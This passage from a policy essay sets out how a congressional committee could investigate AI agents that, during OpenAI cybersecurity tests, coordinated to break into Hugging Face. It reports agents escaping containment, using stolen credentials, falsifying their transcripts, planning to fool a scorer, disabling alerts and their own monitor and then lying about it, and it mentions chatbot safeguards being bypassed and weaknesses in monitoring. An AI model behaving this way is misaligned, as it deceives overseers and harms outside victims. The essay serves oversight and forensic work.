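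An inquiry with a short scope is also more likely to misdescribe what the company decided. Casar wrote in September that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that the company had allowed its tests to continue each time. That is accurate for June, but in July OpenAI stopped its cybersecurity tests before resuming them on the 7th, as CyberScoop reported. Staff therefore made a second decision, to restart the tests. The public does not know who approved it, what that person had heard about the agents' message board, or whether anyone objected.

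An inquiry into a single incident would also be too narrow. On 4 August, the UK government's AI Security Institute disclosed that OpenAI's agents had taken two unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts during its tests. Neither action was necessary for the task. A committee that examined only the Hugging Face attack could not tell whether it was an isolated incident or part of a broader problem with how OpenAI's agents behave during tests. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover this question.

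### Why the company's whole history is too wide

In his first question, Blumenthal asked for every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and engaged in unauthorised activities, with no time limit. Hawley's request went back to the company's founding. The early years would take OpenAI little effort to cover, since for most of its existence it had no agents capable of breaking into anything. Recent years are harder because "unauthorised" can describe both an attack on another company and an agent installing a piece of software without permission. A company that has to search for both can take months, then send a list in which the serious cases are hard to find.

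House Democrats worded this question better. They asked about the past year and gave examples of what counted, such as an agent obtaining credentials the company had not issued, disabling monitoring or changing its own permissions. They also asked OpenAI to separate events in training, testing and internal use, and to say how many it had disclosed to anyone.

A chair could combine the approaches by asking for different amounts of detail. For the Hugging Face incident, the committee would request full records from 1 May, shortly before the first entry on the message board, to 26 August, when OpenAI published its report. For every other incident in the past year, it would request one page listing the date, the model, the systems the agent reached and the people OpenAI told. If there were about 80 incidents, as California's complaint suggests, committee staff could read these pages in an afternoon.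 They would then request full records only where an agent had entered someone else's system or OpenAI employees had overridden an alarm.

The chair should also write down what would justify going further back, such as a sign of the same behaviour before May. A journalist's interest in an unrelated episode would not be enough, even if members want to pursue it.

How far a committee should look into training is less clear. METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR acknowledged that such an investigation could take weeks or months and that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. A committee could reasonably leave training out of its first report but ask OpenAI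 for any such analysis it has already done.

### The preservation notice

The committee's first letter to the company should be a preservation notice, which lists the records the committee expects to need and asks the company to suspend any automatic or planned deletion. The letter should not request any documents yet, which leaves the company little to negotiate over. It takes a day to write, and an incoming chair can send it in December, before gaining the power to subpoena.

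Equifax lost weeks of staff chats because nobody had switched off automatic deletion. An AI developer has more ways to lose evidence. Engineers who find an intruder in a service are right to rebuild it, but rebuilding may erase the intruder's traces. OpenAI erased traces this way when it rebuilt the agents' message board in July, but it had first saved a copy of the old storage. The notice should ask engineers to save a copy every time before they rebuild.

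Some records were lost without anyone deciding to delete them. The agents' working environments sometimes reset themselves, which erased the latest part of an agent's transcript. METR estimated that resets had removed records of 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they joined the board. Nobody can recover that material, but OpenAI can list the gaps so that staff do not mistake missing records for inactivity.

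The notice should also cover the models. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the internal model behind most of the attack and restricted researchers' access to it. Those are sensible precautions, but if OpenAI later deleted the model to save space or reduce risk, nobody could rerun the test to see why the agents behaved as they did. The committee should ask OpenAI to keep, on its own premises, the model, the version of the test it ran and the settings it used.

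The cost of storage is not a good reason to delete transcripts. Developers measure text in tokens, which are word fragments averaging about four characters. A transcript of ten million tokens takes up roughly 40 megabytes, so transcripts of that length from 50,000 agents would total about two terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Network logs can be much larger, so a company may reasonably ask to keep them for fewer machines.

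Hugging Face, Modal, JFrog, Irregular and CrowdStrike should get notices on the same day. CrowdStrike is included because OpenAI says the firm has advised it since early in the response. California's lawsuit requires OpenAI to preserve evidence, but it does not by itself require this of firms the state has not sued.

### Nine kinds of record

Each of these records helps answer a different question, so a committee that relies on only one or two will have to guess at the other answers.

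| Record | Question it answers | What to request from OpenAI and others |
|---|---|---|
| Agent transcripts | What did the agents do, and what reasons did they give? | An index of every run, then full transcripts for the runs staff select |
| Network and access logs | Which systems did the agents reach, and when? | OpenAI's, Hugging Face's and Modal's logs for the same hours |
| Test configurations and scoring rules | What did the company tell the agents to do, and what earned a pass? | The ExploitGym instructions, time limits, network permissions and list of disabled safeguards |
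| Monitoring alerts | When could the company have known? | The alerts of 27 June and 19 July, with the time someone opened each one |
| Staff messages | What did people understand at the time? | Messages from the team that saw agents online in late May, and from the staff on call in June |
| Decisions to continue | Who could have stopped the tests, and why did they not? | The approval to restart on 7 July, and the list of people with authority to halt a run |
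| Notices to victims | Whom did the company warn, and how soon? | Every notice to Hugging Face, Modal's customer and the other account holders |
| Board papers | What did directors know? | Papers and minutes of the Safety and Security Committee from May to August |
| Vendor contracts | Who had to set up, watch and report on a test? | Contracts, written instructions and later changes |

Investigators should examine the test configuration more closely than they usually do. In the transcripts, the agents planned at length how to deceive a scorer that they expected to read everything they had done, but OpenAI had not switched on any such check. An investigator who read only the transcripts would have wrongly concluded that it was running.

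Decisions to continue may be the hardest to find, since people rarely document a choice not to intervene. Staff should ask for the duty roster, the entries in the incident-tracking system and the messages sent in the hour after each alert, then interview the people named in them. In its August report, OpenAI promised to centralise its incident response, which suggests different teams handled the earlier alarms. If so, each team may have information that the others never saw.

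Notices to victims are easier to obtain, and they can settle small disputes. According to most accounts, OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison lists that contact under 16 July, the day Hugging Face published its disclosure. The discrepancy may only reflect different time zones, and the original message would resolve it. To establish who knew what, and in which order, a committee should ask for every time in Coordinated Universal Time, as METR did.

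### Checking the agents' records against other logs

An agent's transcript is less independent than the evidence in most investigations, because the agent's own actions can affect what it contains. METR counted at least 96 transcripts with falsified entries and expected the true figure to be somewhat higher, since its automated search had missed some cases that the reviewers already knew about. The falsified entries it found were fairly obvious, but subtler ones would have been harder to find.

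Alert logs have a similar weakness, because agents can disable the alerts or the monitors. On 3 October an OpenAI agent that had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app switched off safety alerts meant for the company's security team. Three days later another agent removed its own monitor while copying some code, then told the programmer that it had not, NDTV reported. OpenAI has also seen agents launch software with monitoring switched off in several cases. A day without alerts may therefore mean that the monitor was not running, so the committee needs a record of when each monitor was working.

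Staff should compare transcripts and alerts with logs that the agents could not alter. For each log, they should ask which machine stored it, who could change it, and whether the agents ever had administrator access to that machine. By the time OpenAI copied the contents of the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had changed anything important but could not rule it out.

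Logs held by another company are usually safer. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, and OpenAI had no control over that record. Hugging Face should still answer the same three questions, because the agents had administrator access to part of its network too. The best evidence is a log that the system copies immediately to separate storage, where nobody can edit it.

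Staff should compare the transcripts and logs in both directions. To find out whether any transcripts are missing, they can start with an event in Hugging Face's log and look for the agent that caused it. To find out whether an action in a transcript really happened, they can look for its trace in a network log. Accountants check a company's books in much the same way, by following invoices into the ledger and ledger entries back to invoices.

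The inquiry depends on accurate times. The transcripts that OpenAI gave METR had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those with the time and computing power available. METR estimated the missing times and tested its method on 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved. A committee has months rather than days, so it can ask OpenAI to retrieve the remaining exact times for the runs that matter.

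### How many transcripts to read

A committee cannot read all the records it obtains. A transcript of five million tokens contains nearly four million words, which would take one person about 250 hours to read. Staff will have to use search software and read a sample, and they should know beforehand what they can conclude from a sample of a given size.

Suppose a developer ran 10,000 agents, and staff want to know how many tried to enter an outside system. They read the transcripts of 300 agents chosen at random and find no attempts. If a share *p* of all the agents had made an attempt, the chance of missing every case would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. Staff can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 100 of the 10,000 agents made an attempt, but they cannot conclude that none did.

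A hundred agents is a lot if each could break into a company, so staff might want a 95% chance of finding at least one case even when only ten agents are affected. If they read *n* transcripts, the chance of missing all ten is roughly (1 − *n*/10,000)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 2,600. With 300 transcripts, they would have only about a 26% chance of finding one. If a single agent were affected, they would have to read 9,500 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding it.

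These figures assume that readers catch every case in the transcripts they read. If they catch only half, there could still be about 200 affected agents after 300 clean transcripts, twice as many as if they caught every case. Staff can measure the share that readers, human or machine, catch by adding some of the 96 transcripts known to contain falsified entries to the sample without telling them.

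The committee's staff should choose the sample themselves from an index of every run. They should also check the index against the company's records of computing use, because they cannot sample a run that the company left out of the index.

### Why coordinated agents need a targeted search as well

Random sampling can limit how many agents could have misbehaved, but it reveals little about how much any one of them mattered. In July a single agent found the working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others. A random sample of 300 agents from 10,000 would have had a 3% chance of including that agent. METR randomly sampled 30 agents that had used the message board and found that nine had received work that originated with one coordinating agent. A random sample would probably have shown that the agents were organised, but it would probably not have included the agent that organised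 them.

Staff therefore also need to follow the connections between agents. They can start with a known message, a stolen credential or an outside address, find every agent that used it, and then find the agents that those agents wrote to. Investigators normally work through a conspiracy this way, and it finds the important participants much faster than a random search does.

But a targeted search finds only what the searchers thought to look for. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, METR picked 100 random messages from the board and found that 15 were about the attack. It could trace only three of those 15 to an agent in the set. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the attack activity. Without the random check, the reviewers might have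 described that part of the attack as the whole.

OpenAI then ran a simpler, broader search that produced 1,196 transcripts. METR drew another 100 messages at random and traced 99 to agents in the enlarged set. With one message untraced, nearly 5% of the messages could still have come from agents outside the set, but that is good enough for most purposes. A committee should likewise search for what it knows about and then sample at random to estimate what the search missed.

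### Who was responsible when a vendor ran the test

When a vendor built the test, the inquiry also has to cover the vendor. Irregular, which built Anthropic's test environments, also tested OpenAI's models. In their letter to OpenAI, House Democrats described a separate incident, identified by Irregular, in which the models reached the internet after being told they had no access. A misconfiguration had left an opening, and the models also exploited a security flaw. None of the letter's 23 numbered questions mentions Irregular.

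In both cases, the models had internet access that they were not supposed to have. A committee that investigated each developer separately might record two unrelated mistakes. If it also investigated the vendor, Irregular, it could ask whether Irregular had used the same configuration for both clients, whether it had warned one after finding a problem with the other, and which other developers had used its services. Meta has reported a breach by its own agents, so the committee should ask Irregular whether it ran tests for Meta. It should ask the same about Google.

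This does not mean that Irregular was at fault. Anthropic called its case a misunderstanding, and a vendor can follow an ambiguous instruction and still build something the client did not intend. Irregular itself also identified the OpenAI incident, which counts in its favour. To divide responsibility fairly, staff need to know who was responsible for setting up the test, monitoring it and notifying anyone it harmed, and they need each party's records on all three.

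| Duty | Request from the developer | Request from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the test | The written specification, and what the developer told the model about internet access | The configuration as built, any check that the connection was closed, and later changes |
| Monitoring the test | The names of staff who could watch the runs, and the events that would trigger an alert | Traffic logs, and messages in which employees remarked on unusual activity |
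| Notifying victims | The date it learned that a target was real, and every notice it sent | The date it told the developer, and any contract term that stopped it from contacting the victim |

The contract may leave one of these duties unassigned. Anthropic's earliest known break-in happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find it until it searched its records in July. If Anthropic thought Irregular was watching the network, and Irregular thought Anthropic was reading the transcripts, the committee would have found a practice worth changing without proving that anyone was careless. Congress could require every contract for such tests to name one party that must confirm isolation before each run and one that must warn victims.

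The developer should probably be the one to warn victims, because it has the transcripts and can tell what the agent took. A vendor that depends on a few large clients may also hesitate to contact a victim without permission. But the vendor can check a network connection before the test starts, and it should have to show that it did.

The committee should send its questions to the developer and the vendor on the same day and ask each to answer separately. Companies that share a contract and expect a lawsuit have a strong incentive to agree on a story, and the differences between their first accounts may be the most useful evidence either provides.

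## Where Congress can find technical expertise

Staff do most of the work in a congressional inquiry, and some of them know AI well. Whoever drafted the House Democrats' August question to Anthropic, about whether a model's written reasoning shows what drives its behaviour, had evidently read the research. This expertise weakens the argument, often made by people who would rather keep Congress out of AI breaches, that its members could not understand the evidence. Those people can point to some embarrassing hearings, such as the one in 2018 when a senator asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook could sustain a business whose users paid nothing.

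To check an AI developer's answers, a committee needs an incident forensics specialist who can reconstruct an intrusion from logs, a machine-learning engineer who has built and run AI agents, and an evaluation designer who can judge whether a test's instructions and scoring encouraged cheating. It also needs lawyers who can handle subpoenas, privilege and interviews, and most committees have these lawyers but not the technical specialists.

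One technical specialist cannot easily do another's job. A forensic expert can show that an agent used a stolen password at a particular minute. The Decoder reported that METR also wants investigators to establish what "motives" lay behind an agent's misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. People who investigate human hackers rarely have to explain how the hackers were trained.

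Without specialists of their own, committees learn mostly from the industry. At a hearing on 4 June, the chair, Andy Ogles, described months of round tables and briefings with AI companies and security firms (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). The four witnesses came from Google, the developers' joint body, a security start-up and a digital-rights group. According to a timeline OpenAI published later, its agents had already had internet access for nine days at the time of the hearing. Members can learn what models can do from developers' briefings, but they should not expect to learn about a developer's failures that way.

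### Staff cuts and the Office of Technology Assessment

House committees employed about 2,000 people in 1994. The Republicans who won the House that November cut the number to about 1,250 within a year, and it has stayed well below the 1994 level since. Senate committees made smaller cuts. Most committee staff write legislation or run hearings, so an investigation into an AI developer may have only a few full-time staff.

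The same majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress had created in 1972 to study science and technology for its committees. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office and chose its studies. Its staff of about 140 worked with outside panels of academics, companies and other interested groups, and set out options for Congress instead of recommending one. The office produced about 750 reports, including one in 1994 on information security in computer networks.

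The new majority wanted to cut Congress's own spending, and the office cost about $22 million a year. Critics also said its studies took too long, often 18 months or more, and duplicated work done elsewhere. Some Republicans still resented its sceptical reports on President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Congress stopped funding it, and it closed on 29 September 1995.

Congress could reopen the Office of Technology Assessment by funding it, because it never repealed the law that created the office. Several members have tried to do this. In 2019 House appropriators proposed $6 million for the office, but the final budget included nothing. The same year, a study Congress commissioned from the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening existing agencies and adding a small advisory office. By then the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had set up a science and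 technology team that does much of the Office of Technology Assessment's former work.

A revived office would help Congress write AI laws, but it would probably not have investigated the Hugging Face attack. The original office studied whole technologies, and a two-year study of AI agents would do little for a committee chair who needs to interpret a log right away. The new one would help an inquiry mainly by keeping a permanent group of engineers whom committees could borrow.

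### Borrowing and hiring specialists

Committees can already borrow employees, called detailees, from federal agencies, which often keep paying them. CISA and the FBI have some of the government's best forensic specialists, but both may have helped respond to the breach, and an administration that dislikes an inquiry can decline to lend anyone. GAO, which works for Congress, can also lend staff to a committee for up to a year.

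Technology fellows are engineers and scientists who spend about a year in a congressional office, usually paid by an outside organisation. TechCongress, a non-profit, places people with computing backgrounds, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science has run a similar programme for scientists since 1973. A fellow may be the cheapest way to find a machine-learning engineer, but a committee that needs one urgently cannot wait for the next annual intake.

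The Congressional Research Service can explain the law and published research within days and help staff draft questions. It has no right to a company's records and does not investigate breaches.

Consultants have the most relevant experience, though a committee needs approval from its chamber's administrative committee to hire them. The Senate Intelligence Committee used outside analysts in its inquiry into Russian propaganda on social media. Facebook, Twitter and Google gave the committee data, including more than ten million tweets, on accounts run by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company whose employees posed as Americans online. The committee passed the data to two groups, one led by Oxford University and the other by the security firm New Knowledge.

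Both groups reported in December 2018. New Knowledge found that the Russian posts had received more than twice as many reactions on Instagram as on Facebook, although the company that owned both platforms had drawn little attention to Instagram. The Oxford researchers complained that some of Google's information was hard to analyse because it came as PDF pages instead of spreadsheets. A committee that subpoenas logs from OpenAI should therefore specify the file format.

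| Source | Cost to the committee | Speed | Access to evidence | Risk of a conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee staff | Full salaries | Immediate if already employed | Whatever the committee obtains | Low, unless they came from the industry or hope to join it |
| Agency detailees | Often little | Weeks to months | Same as staff, if the chair agrees | High if their agency took part in the events |
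| Technology fellows | Little | Immediate if already in place | Decided by the chair | Depends on their funder and last employer |
| Consultants | High | Weeks | Decided by their contract | High, because developers may be clients |
| Congressional Research Service | None | Days to weeks | No right to company records | Low |
| GAO | None | Usually months | Strong rights over agencies, few over companies | Low |

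### GAO's test of four chatbots

GAO recently showed that Congress can get technical work done on AI products without asking the developers. Senator Maggie Hassan requested the work as ranking member of the Joint Economic Committee, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). She wanted to know how people could use commercial AI to threaten national security or damage the economy.

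In spring 2026, GAO's investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about an attack meant to kill many people and the other two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid. All four chatbots at first refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators bypassed the safeguards with commonly known techniques.

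According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, each chatbot took less than 12 hours to produce information that could help someone plan an attack. GAO checked the information through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and judged the plans largely viable. It withheld the prompts and did not identify which chatbot produced which plan. The audit took much longer than the tests, running from December 2025 to October 2026, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026).

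The finding that the safeguards failed is solid, because GAO needed only one success per chatbot to show it. GAO's claim that AI had completed in hours what might have taken weeks or months is weaker, because it had no comparison group using an ordinary search engine. When Anthropic raised this, GAO accepted that a comparison would be useful but said it was outside the scope, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). GAO also agreed that it had run too few trials to rank the chatbots.

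Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told ABC News the tests took place "months ago on an older version of ChatGPT" and that the company had since made considerable safety improvements. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on GPT-6 Astra and said that model generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. OpenAI also complained that GAO had not clearly separated what ChatGPT contributed from what the investigators added.

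OpenAI's objection is reasonable about how dangerous ChatGPT was in November, but it does not affect the finding that the safeguards failed in the spring, when the public was using the version tested. The rerun is also weak evidence about the newer model, because OpenAI ran it and because a person who meets a refusal will try something else instead of repeating the old request. GAO could test each new model itself, with investigators who are free to adapt, but if each test takes ten months, developers will always be able to say that the model has changed.

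GAO has run covert tests for Congress for years. GAO's *Investigative Operations* (2007) describes a team of investigators, auditors and analysts, created in 2005, that tested federal agencies' defences. It was unusual for GAO to test private companies' products, and it made no recommendations because it had no agency to address them to, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Republicans also ask GAO for technical work. In March, August Pfluger, the chair of a House subcommittee, asked GAO to review terrorist threats involving AI, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Pfluger Requests GAO Review of Threats Posed by AI-Enabled Terrorism* (2026).

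### When GAO needs someone else's logs

GAO ran its chatbot test with accounts that anyone could open, but a breach investigation depends on records that the company holds. The lack of such records limited even the chatbot test. Two companies removed parts of the investigators' chat histories, and without the companies' internal records, GAO could not determine whether this was a safety measure or an error.

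An audit that GAO published in September is a better guide to what GAO could do about a breach. GAO spent 18 months trying to establish which government computer systems the staff of DOGE, President Trump's cost-cutting team, had entered at six agencies, and how well the agencies had protected those systems. It could not fully answer either question, even though it has a legal right to federal agencies' records.

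Two agencies told GAO that they had found no security incidents involving their DOGE teams. GAO could not verify this because the agencies denied it access to the systems that track incidents and user activity, according to MeriTalk's *GAO*. One agency called the audit a "fishing expedition". FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (2026) reported that another, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, disputed GAO's authority to conduct an audit at a ranking member's request. GAO replied that it had ample authority, but it never got the records.

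GAO would have less leverage over OpenAI because it has no general right to a private company's files. Its work on AI developers has relied on what they choose to say. For a 2024 assessment of generative AI, it interviewed eight developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about how they protected sensitive data, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns of privacy, transparency issues in commercial generative AI development*. Another GAO assessment, *AI and Cybersecurity*, published on 20 November 2026, took its examples of AI-assisted attacks from industry reporting. Both assessments are useful introductions for new staff, but neither involved a forensic examination of a developer.

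A committee can avoid this problem by subpoenaing the logs itself and borrowing GAO specialists to read them. These detailees would work with the committee's evidence under the chair's direction. GAO's Innovation Lab, which builds data-science tools, would be a sensible place to look for them, though GAO has reported that the lab has a staff of only 15.

### Hassan's recruitment and the evidence on staffing

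Hassan's advert for investigators and oversight counsel asked for experience of "complex investigations" and welcomed former congressional staff, lawyers, journalists, law enforcement officers and data analysts, according to Mother Jones' *Democrats are already hiring lawyers to investigate DHS* (2026). Applicants had to describe a previous investigation, including the records they obtained and what they found, according to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Recruit Oversight Lawyers as House Democrats Warn of Accountability*. A law degree was useful but not essential.

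That is a good way to choose investigators, and better than asking only for legal experience. But Mother Jones expected the recruits to concentrate on the Department of Homeland Security, and the advert did not name incident responders or machine-learning engineers. Applications closed on 12 November, eight days after the advert appeared, which favoured people who already follow congressional vacancies. The separate policy adviser post on AI security and safety is closer to what a breach inquiry needs, though one adviser could not cover all three technical skills.

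Hassan has promised hearings early in the new Congress at which experts would explain the weaknesses of AI systems. In NHPR's *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026), she also said she wanted hearings on the causes of recent outages at technology companies and in government systems. An outage inquiry would need some of the same forensic skills as a breach inquiry, so her committee could hire the same specialists for both.

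The evidence that better staffing improves oversight comes mostly from individual cases. In one, the House Judiciary Committee spent 16 months investigating the market power of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, gathered about 1.3 million documents and published a report of about 450 pages in October 2020. Its small team included Lina Khan, a legal scholar already known for her work on Amazon, who could judge the companies' explanations without first learning the subject from them.

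Even one specialist in a senator's office may make a difference. Ron Wyden of Oregon employed Christopher Soghoian, a security researcher who had come to Congress as a technology fellow. In July 2023 Wyden asked the government to have the Cyber Safety Review Board investigate the intrusion into Microsoft's email service, and the government announced that review about two weeks later. It is unclear how much his letter influenced the decision. Members who care about a subject also tend to hire people who understand it, so it is hard to separate the effect of staff expertise from that of the member's interest.

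### A minimum team for one inquiry

The size of the team depends on what the committee wants to find out. Two lawyers and an investigator could probably find out why OpenAI's staff let a test continue on 27 June, with a forensic specialist available to explain the alarm. If the committee also wants to check what the agents did, it needs a larger team, such as the one below, for about six months.

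| Role | Time | Likely source | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lead lawyers, one from each party | Full time | Committee staff | Subpoenas, privilege and interviews |
| Investigator | Full time | Committee staff | The timeline of who knew what |
| Forensic specialist | Full time | GAO or a consultant | Comparing logs from different companies |
| Machine-learning engineer | Full time | Fellow or temporary hire | Agents' transcripts, permissions and settings |
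| Data engineer | Full time | GAO or a temporary hire | Secure storage and search tools |
| Evaluation designer | Half time | Consultant or university researcher | The test's instructions and scoring |

This comes to six and a half people. If each costs $220,000 a year, including benefits, employing them for six months would cost about $715,000, excluding computers and travel. That is a lot for one committee inquiry but a small fraction of the Office of Technology Assessment's annual cost. Borrowed staff would reduce the cost.

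The team would also have much more time than METR's three reviewers, who spent at most 18 person-days on OpenAI's premises. Six and a half people working for six months would have about 800 person-days. The team would still know less about OpenAI's systems than the company's engineers, which is another reason to let OpenAI check the draft.

### Using AI to read transcripts

If the transcripts METR received averaged five million tokens, one person would need more than 160 years of full-time work to read them all. At $2 per million tokens, an AI model could read them once for about $13,000.

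False alarms will be a problem because the important passages are rare. Suppose staff divide the transcripts into a million passages, and 500 of them show an agent trying to get past a safeguard. A model that catches 90% of these will find 450. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other passages, it will produce about 10,000 false alarms, and only about 4% of the flagged passages will show a real attempt. Staff can have a second model recheck the flagged passages and then read the remaining ones themselves, but they should measure how many real attempts the second model wrongly rejects.

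The model may also invent a quotation or attribute one to the wrong agent. Staff can easily catch invented quotations by using ordinary software to search the original transcript for the exact words. A genuine quotation can still mislead out of context, so a person should read the surrounding pages before the committee relies on it. GAO similarly requires its staff to review AI-generated content before using it and to ground it in sources that others can verify.

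Text that OpenAI's agents wrote to deceive the automated scorer might also mislead a model that the committee uses to read the transcripts. The model could accept a falsified entry as true or mistake an agent's message for an instruction. The committee should run the model without internet access or permission to change files, and test it on transcripts known to contain falsified entries.

Staff should also choose their model carefully, because sending transcripts to a commercial service would give confidential evidence to an AI developer, possibly the one under investigation. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would let the committee keep the evidence on its own isolated computers. It may miss more than the best commercial models, but those may refuse to analyse attack commands at all. Staff could test several open-weight models on a few dozen transcripts they have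 already read and choose the one that makes the fewest serious mistakes.

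## How to judge whether an investigation is independent of the company

METR and Redwood's reviewers used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read the Hugging Face transcripts, rather than an isolated open-weight model. OpenAI supplied the computing time. However, the reviewers took no fee and published findings that embarrassed the company. Whether their review was independent depends on which of these facts one considers.

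A committee will learn more by asking seven narrower questions about any investigation:

- Who chose the investigators?
- Who paid them?
- Who set the scope?
- What could they see?
- Who could redact the findings?
- Who decided whether and when to publish?
- What do the investigators stand to lose by criticising the company?

Investigators who take no money from a company can still depend on its goodwill, so a good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. Most of the answers should be in the agreement between the company and the investigators. In September, Hawley asked OpenAI for its agreements with outside reviewers. Any committee that receives an outside review from a company should likewise ask for the agreement before relying on the findings.

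### The METR and Redwood review

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to do the work, so Casar was literally correct to call the reviewers "hand-picked". But METR had published its own account of what such an investigation should cover before the two sides reached an agreement on 29 July, so readers can compare what METR thought necessary with what OpenAI accepted.

METR does not take payment for assessments of this kind. It did accept free credits for running OpenAI's models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth in six days. METR spent the credits on the investigation, so they were not a fee, but the reviewers depended on OpenAI for speed. OpenAI could have made the review much shallower by limiting how fast they could use its models, without withholding any documents. At first it let them process 40 million tokens a minute, and by their third visit it had raised the limit to 400 million.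 If the roughly 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens, feeding them all to the model once would take about two and three-quarter hours at the lower limit and 16 minutes at the higher one.

The review's scope is harder to defend. Fortune reported that OpenAI had confined it to 7–13 July. METR gives the dates as 26 June to 13 July, but it saw only one transcript from before OpenAI wiped the agents' first message board on 6 July. For the rest of the period before the wipe, including 27 June, the day of the alarm, METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that it was not missing any critical steps.

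OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, about the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. Six resemble questions on METR's earlier list. OpenAI asked for the one about the test, perhaps hoping to shift some of the blame to ExploitGym. The question was still fair, and the answer did not excuse the company. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be broken into in the way the instructions require, but METR also pointed to OpenAI's choice to give some agents enough resources to run for days.

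The agreement left out three subjects from METR's list: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how their training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the company's own investigation and its planned fixes. These exclusions probably protected OpenAI more than its redactions did, because most of the excluded subjects concerned the company's conduct.

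Within that scope, OpenAI showed the reviewers a good deal, including transcripts with the agents' original reasoning, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data and trust that they received all of it. They also could not run the internal model, as Hawley complained, so nobody outside the company could check how it would behave in other conditions. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using the model too.

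### What the reviewers could not rule out

Three reviewers had six days to examine more than a thousand enormous transcripts. They could not read them all, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewers took a while to notice some of these errors, and they expect there are others they never found.

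They also worried that GPT-5.6 Sol was too sympathetic to the agents it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described the change as something harmless. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent judged that the first was, if anything, too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

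METR could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis, but the reviewers did not catch it lying. A different developer's model would not have been analyzing its own conduct, though it might have made just as many mistakes. A committee that repeats the analysis should use a model from a company with no stake in the result, at least for a sample.

Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the team, complained publicly that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Investigators are easier to trust when they publicise the weaknesses of their own report.

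### Who controlled the text

OpenAI had the right to redact METR's report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. As a further safeguard, if OpenAI had insisted on an important cut and the two sides had been unable to agree on how to describe it, readers would have learned from the statement on the title page that something was missing.

OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the reviewers changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. Changes in emphasis are harder to judge than redactions because readers can't see them in the published report. A committee could ask for the drafts that METR gave OpenAI after its first two visits and compare them with the published report. If the conclusions about OpenAI became milder while the evidence became stronger, the reviewers should explain why.

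METR has worked with OpenAI on less favourable terms. METR (2026) said that it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the reviewers could not disclose where OpenAI had made redactions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its live safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

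METR did these three projects in one summer, each under different rules about what it could publish. Even a committee that trusts METR needs to know which rules applied to the report it is reading.

METR stands to lose future access to AI companies. Its report acknowledges that its work relies on good relationships with them, and that the reviewers thought about this while drafting. The reviewers stand by their conclusions, and some evidence suggests they did not go easy on OpenAI. For example, they contradicted its July account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. They also told OpenAI that the data from their first two visits was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back to review a much fuller set.

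The reviewers credit OpenAI's cooperation for that improvement and call the exercise an "excellent precedent". It was a good precedent for studying AI agents, but Casar's criticism still applies to how OpenAI used the review in August, when it answered questions about the company by citing a study of its agents.

### OpenAI's November programme

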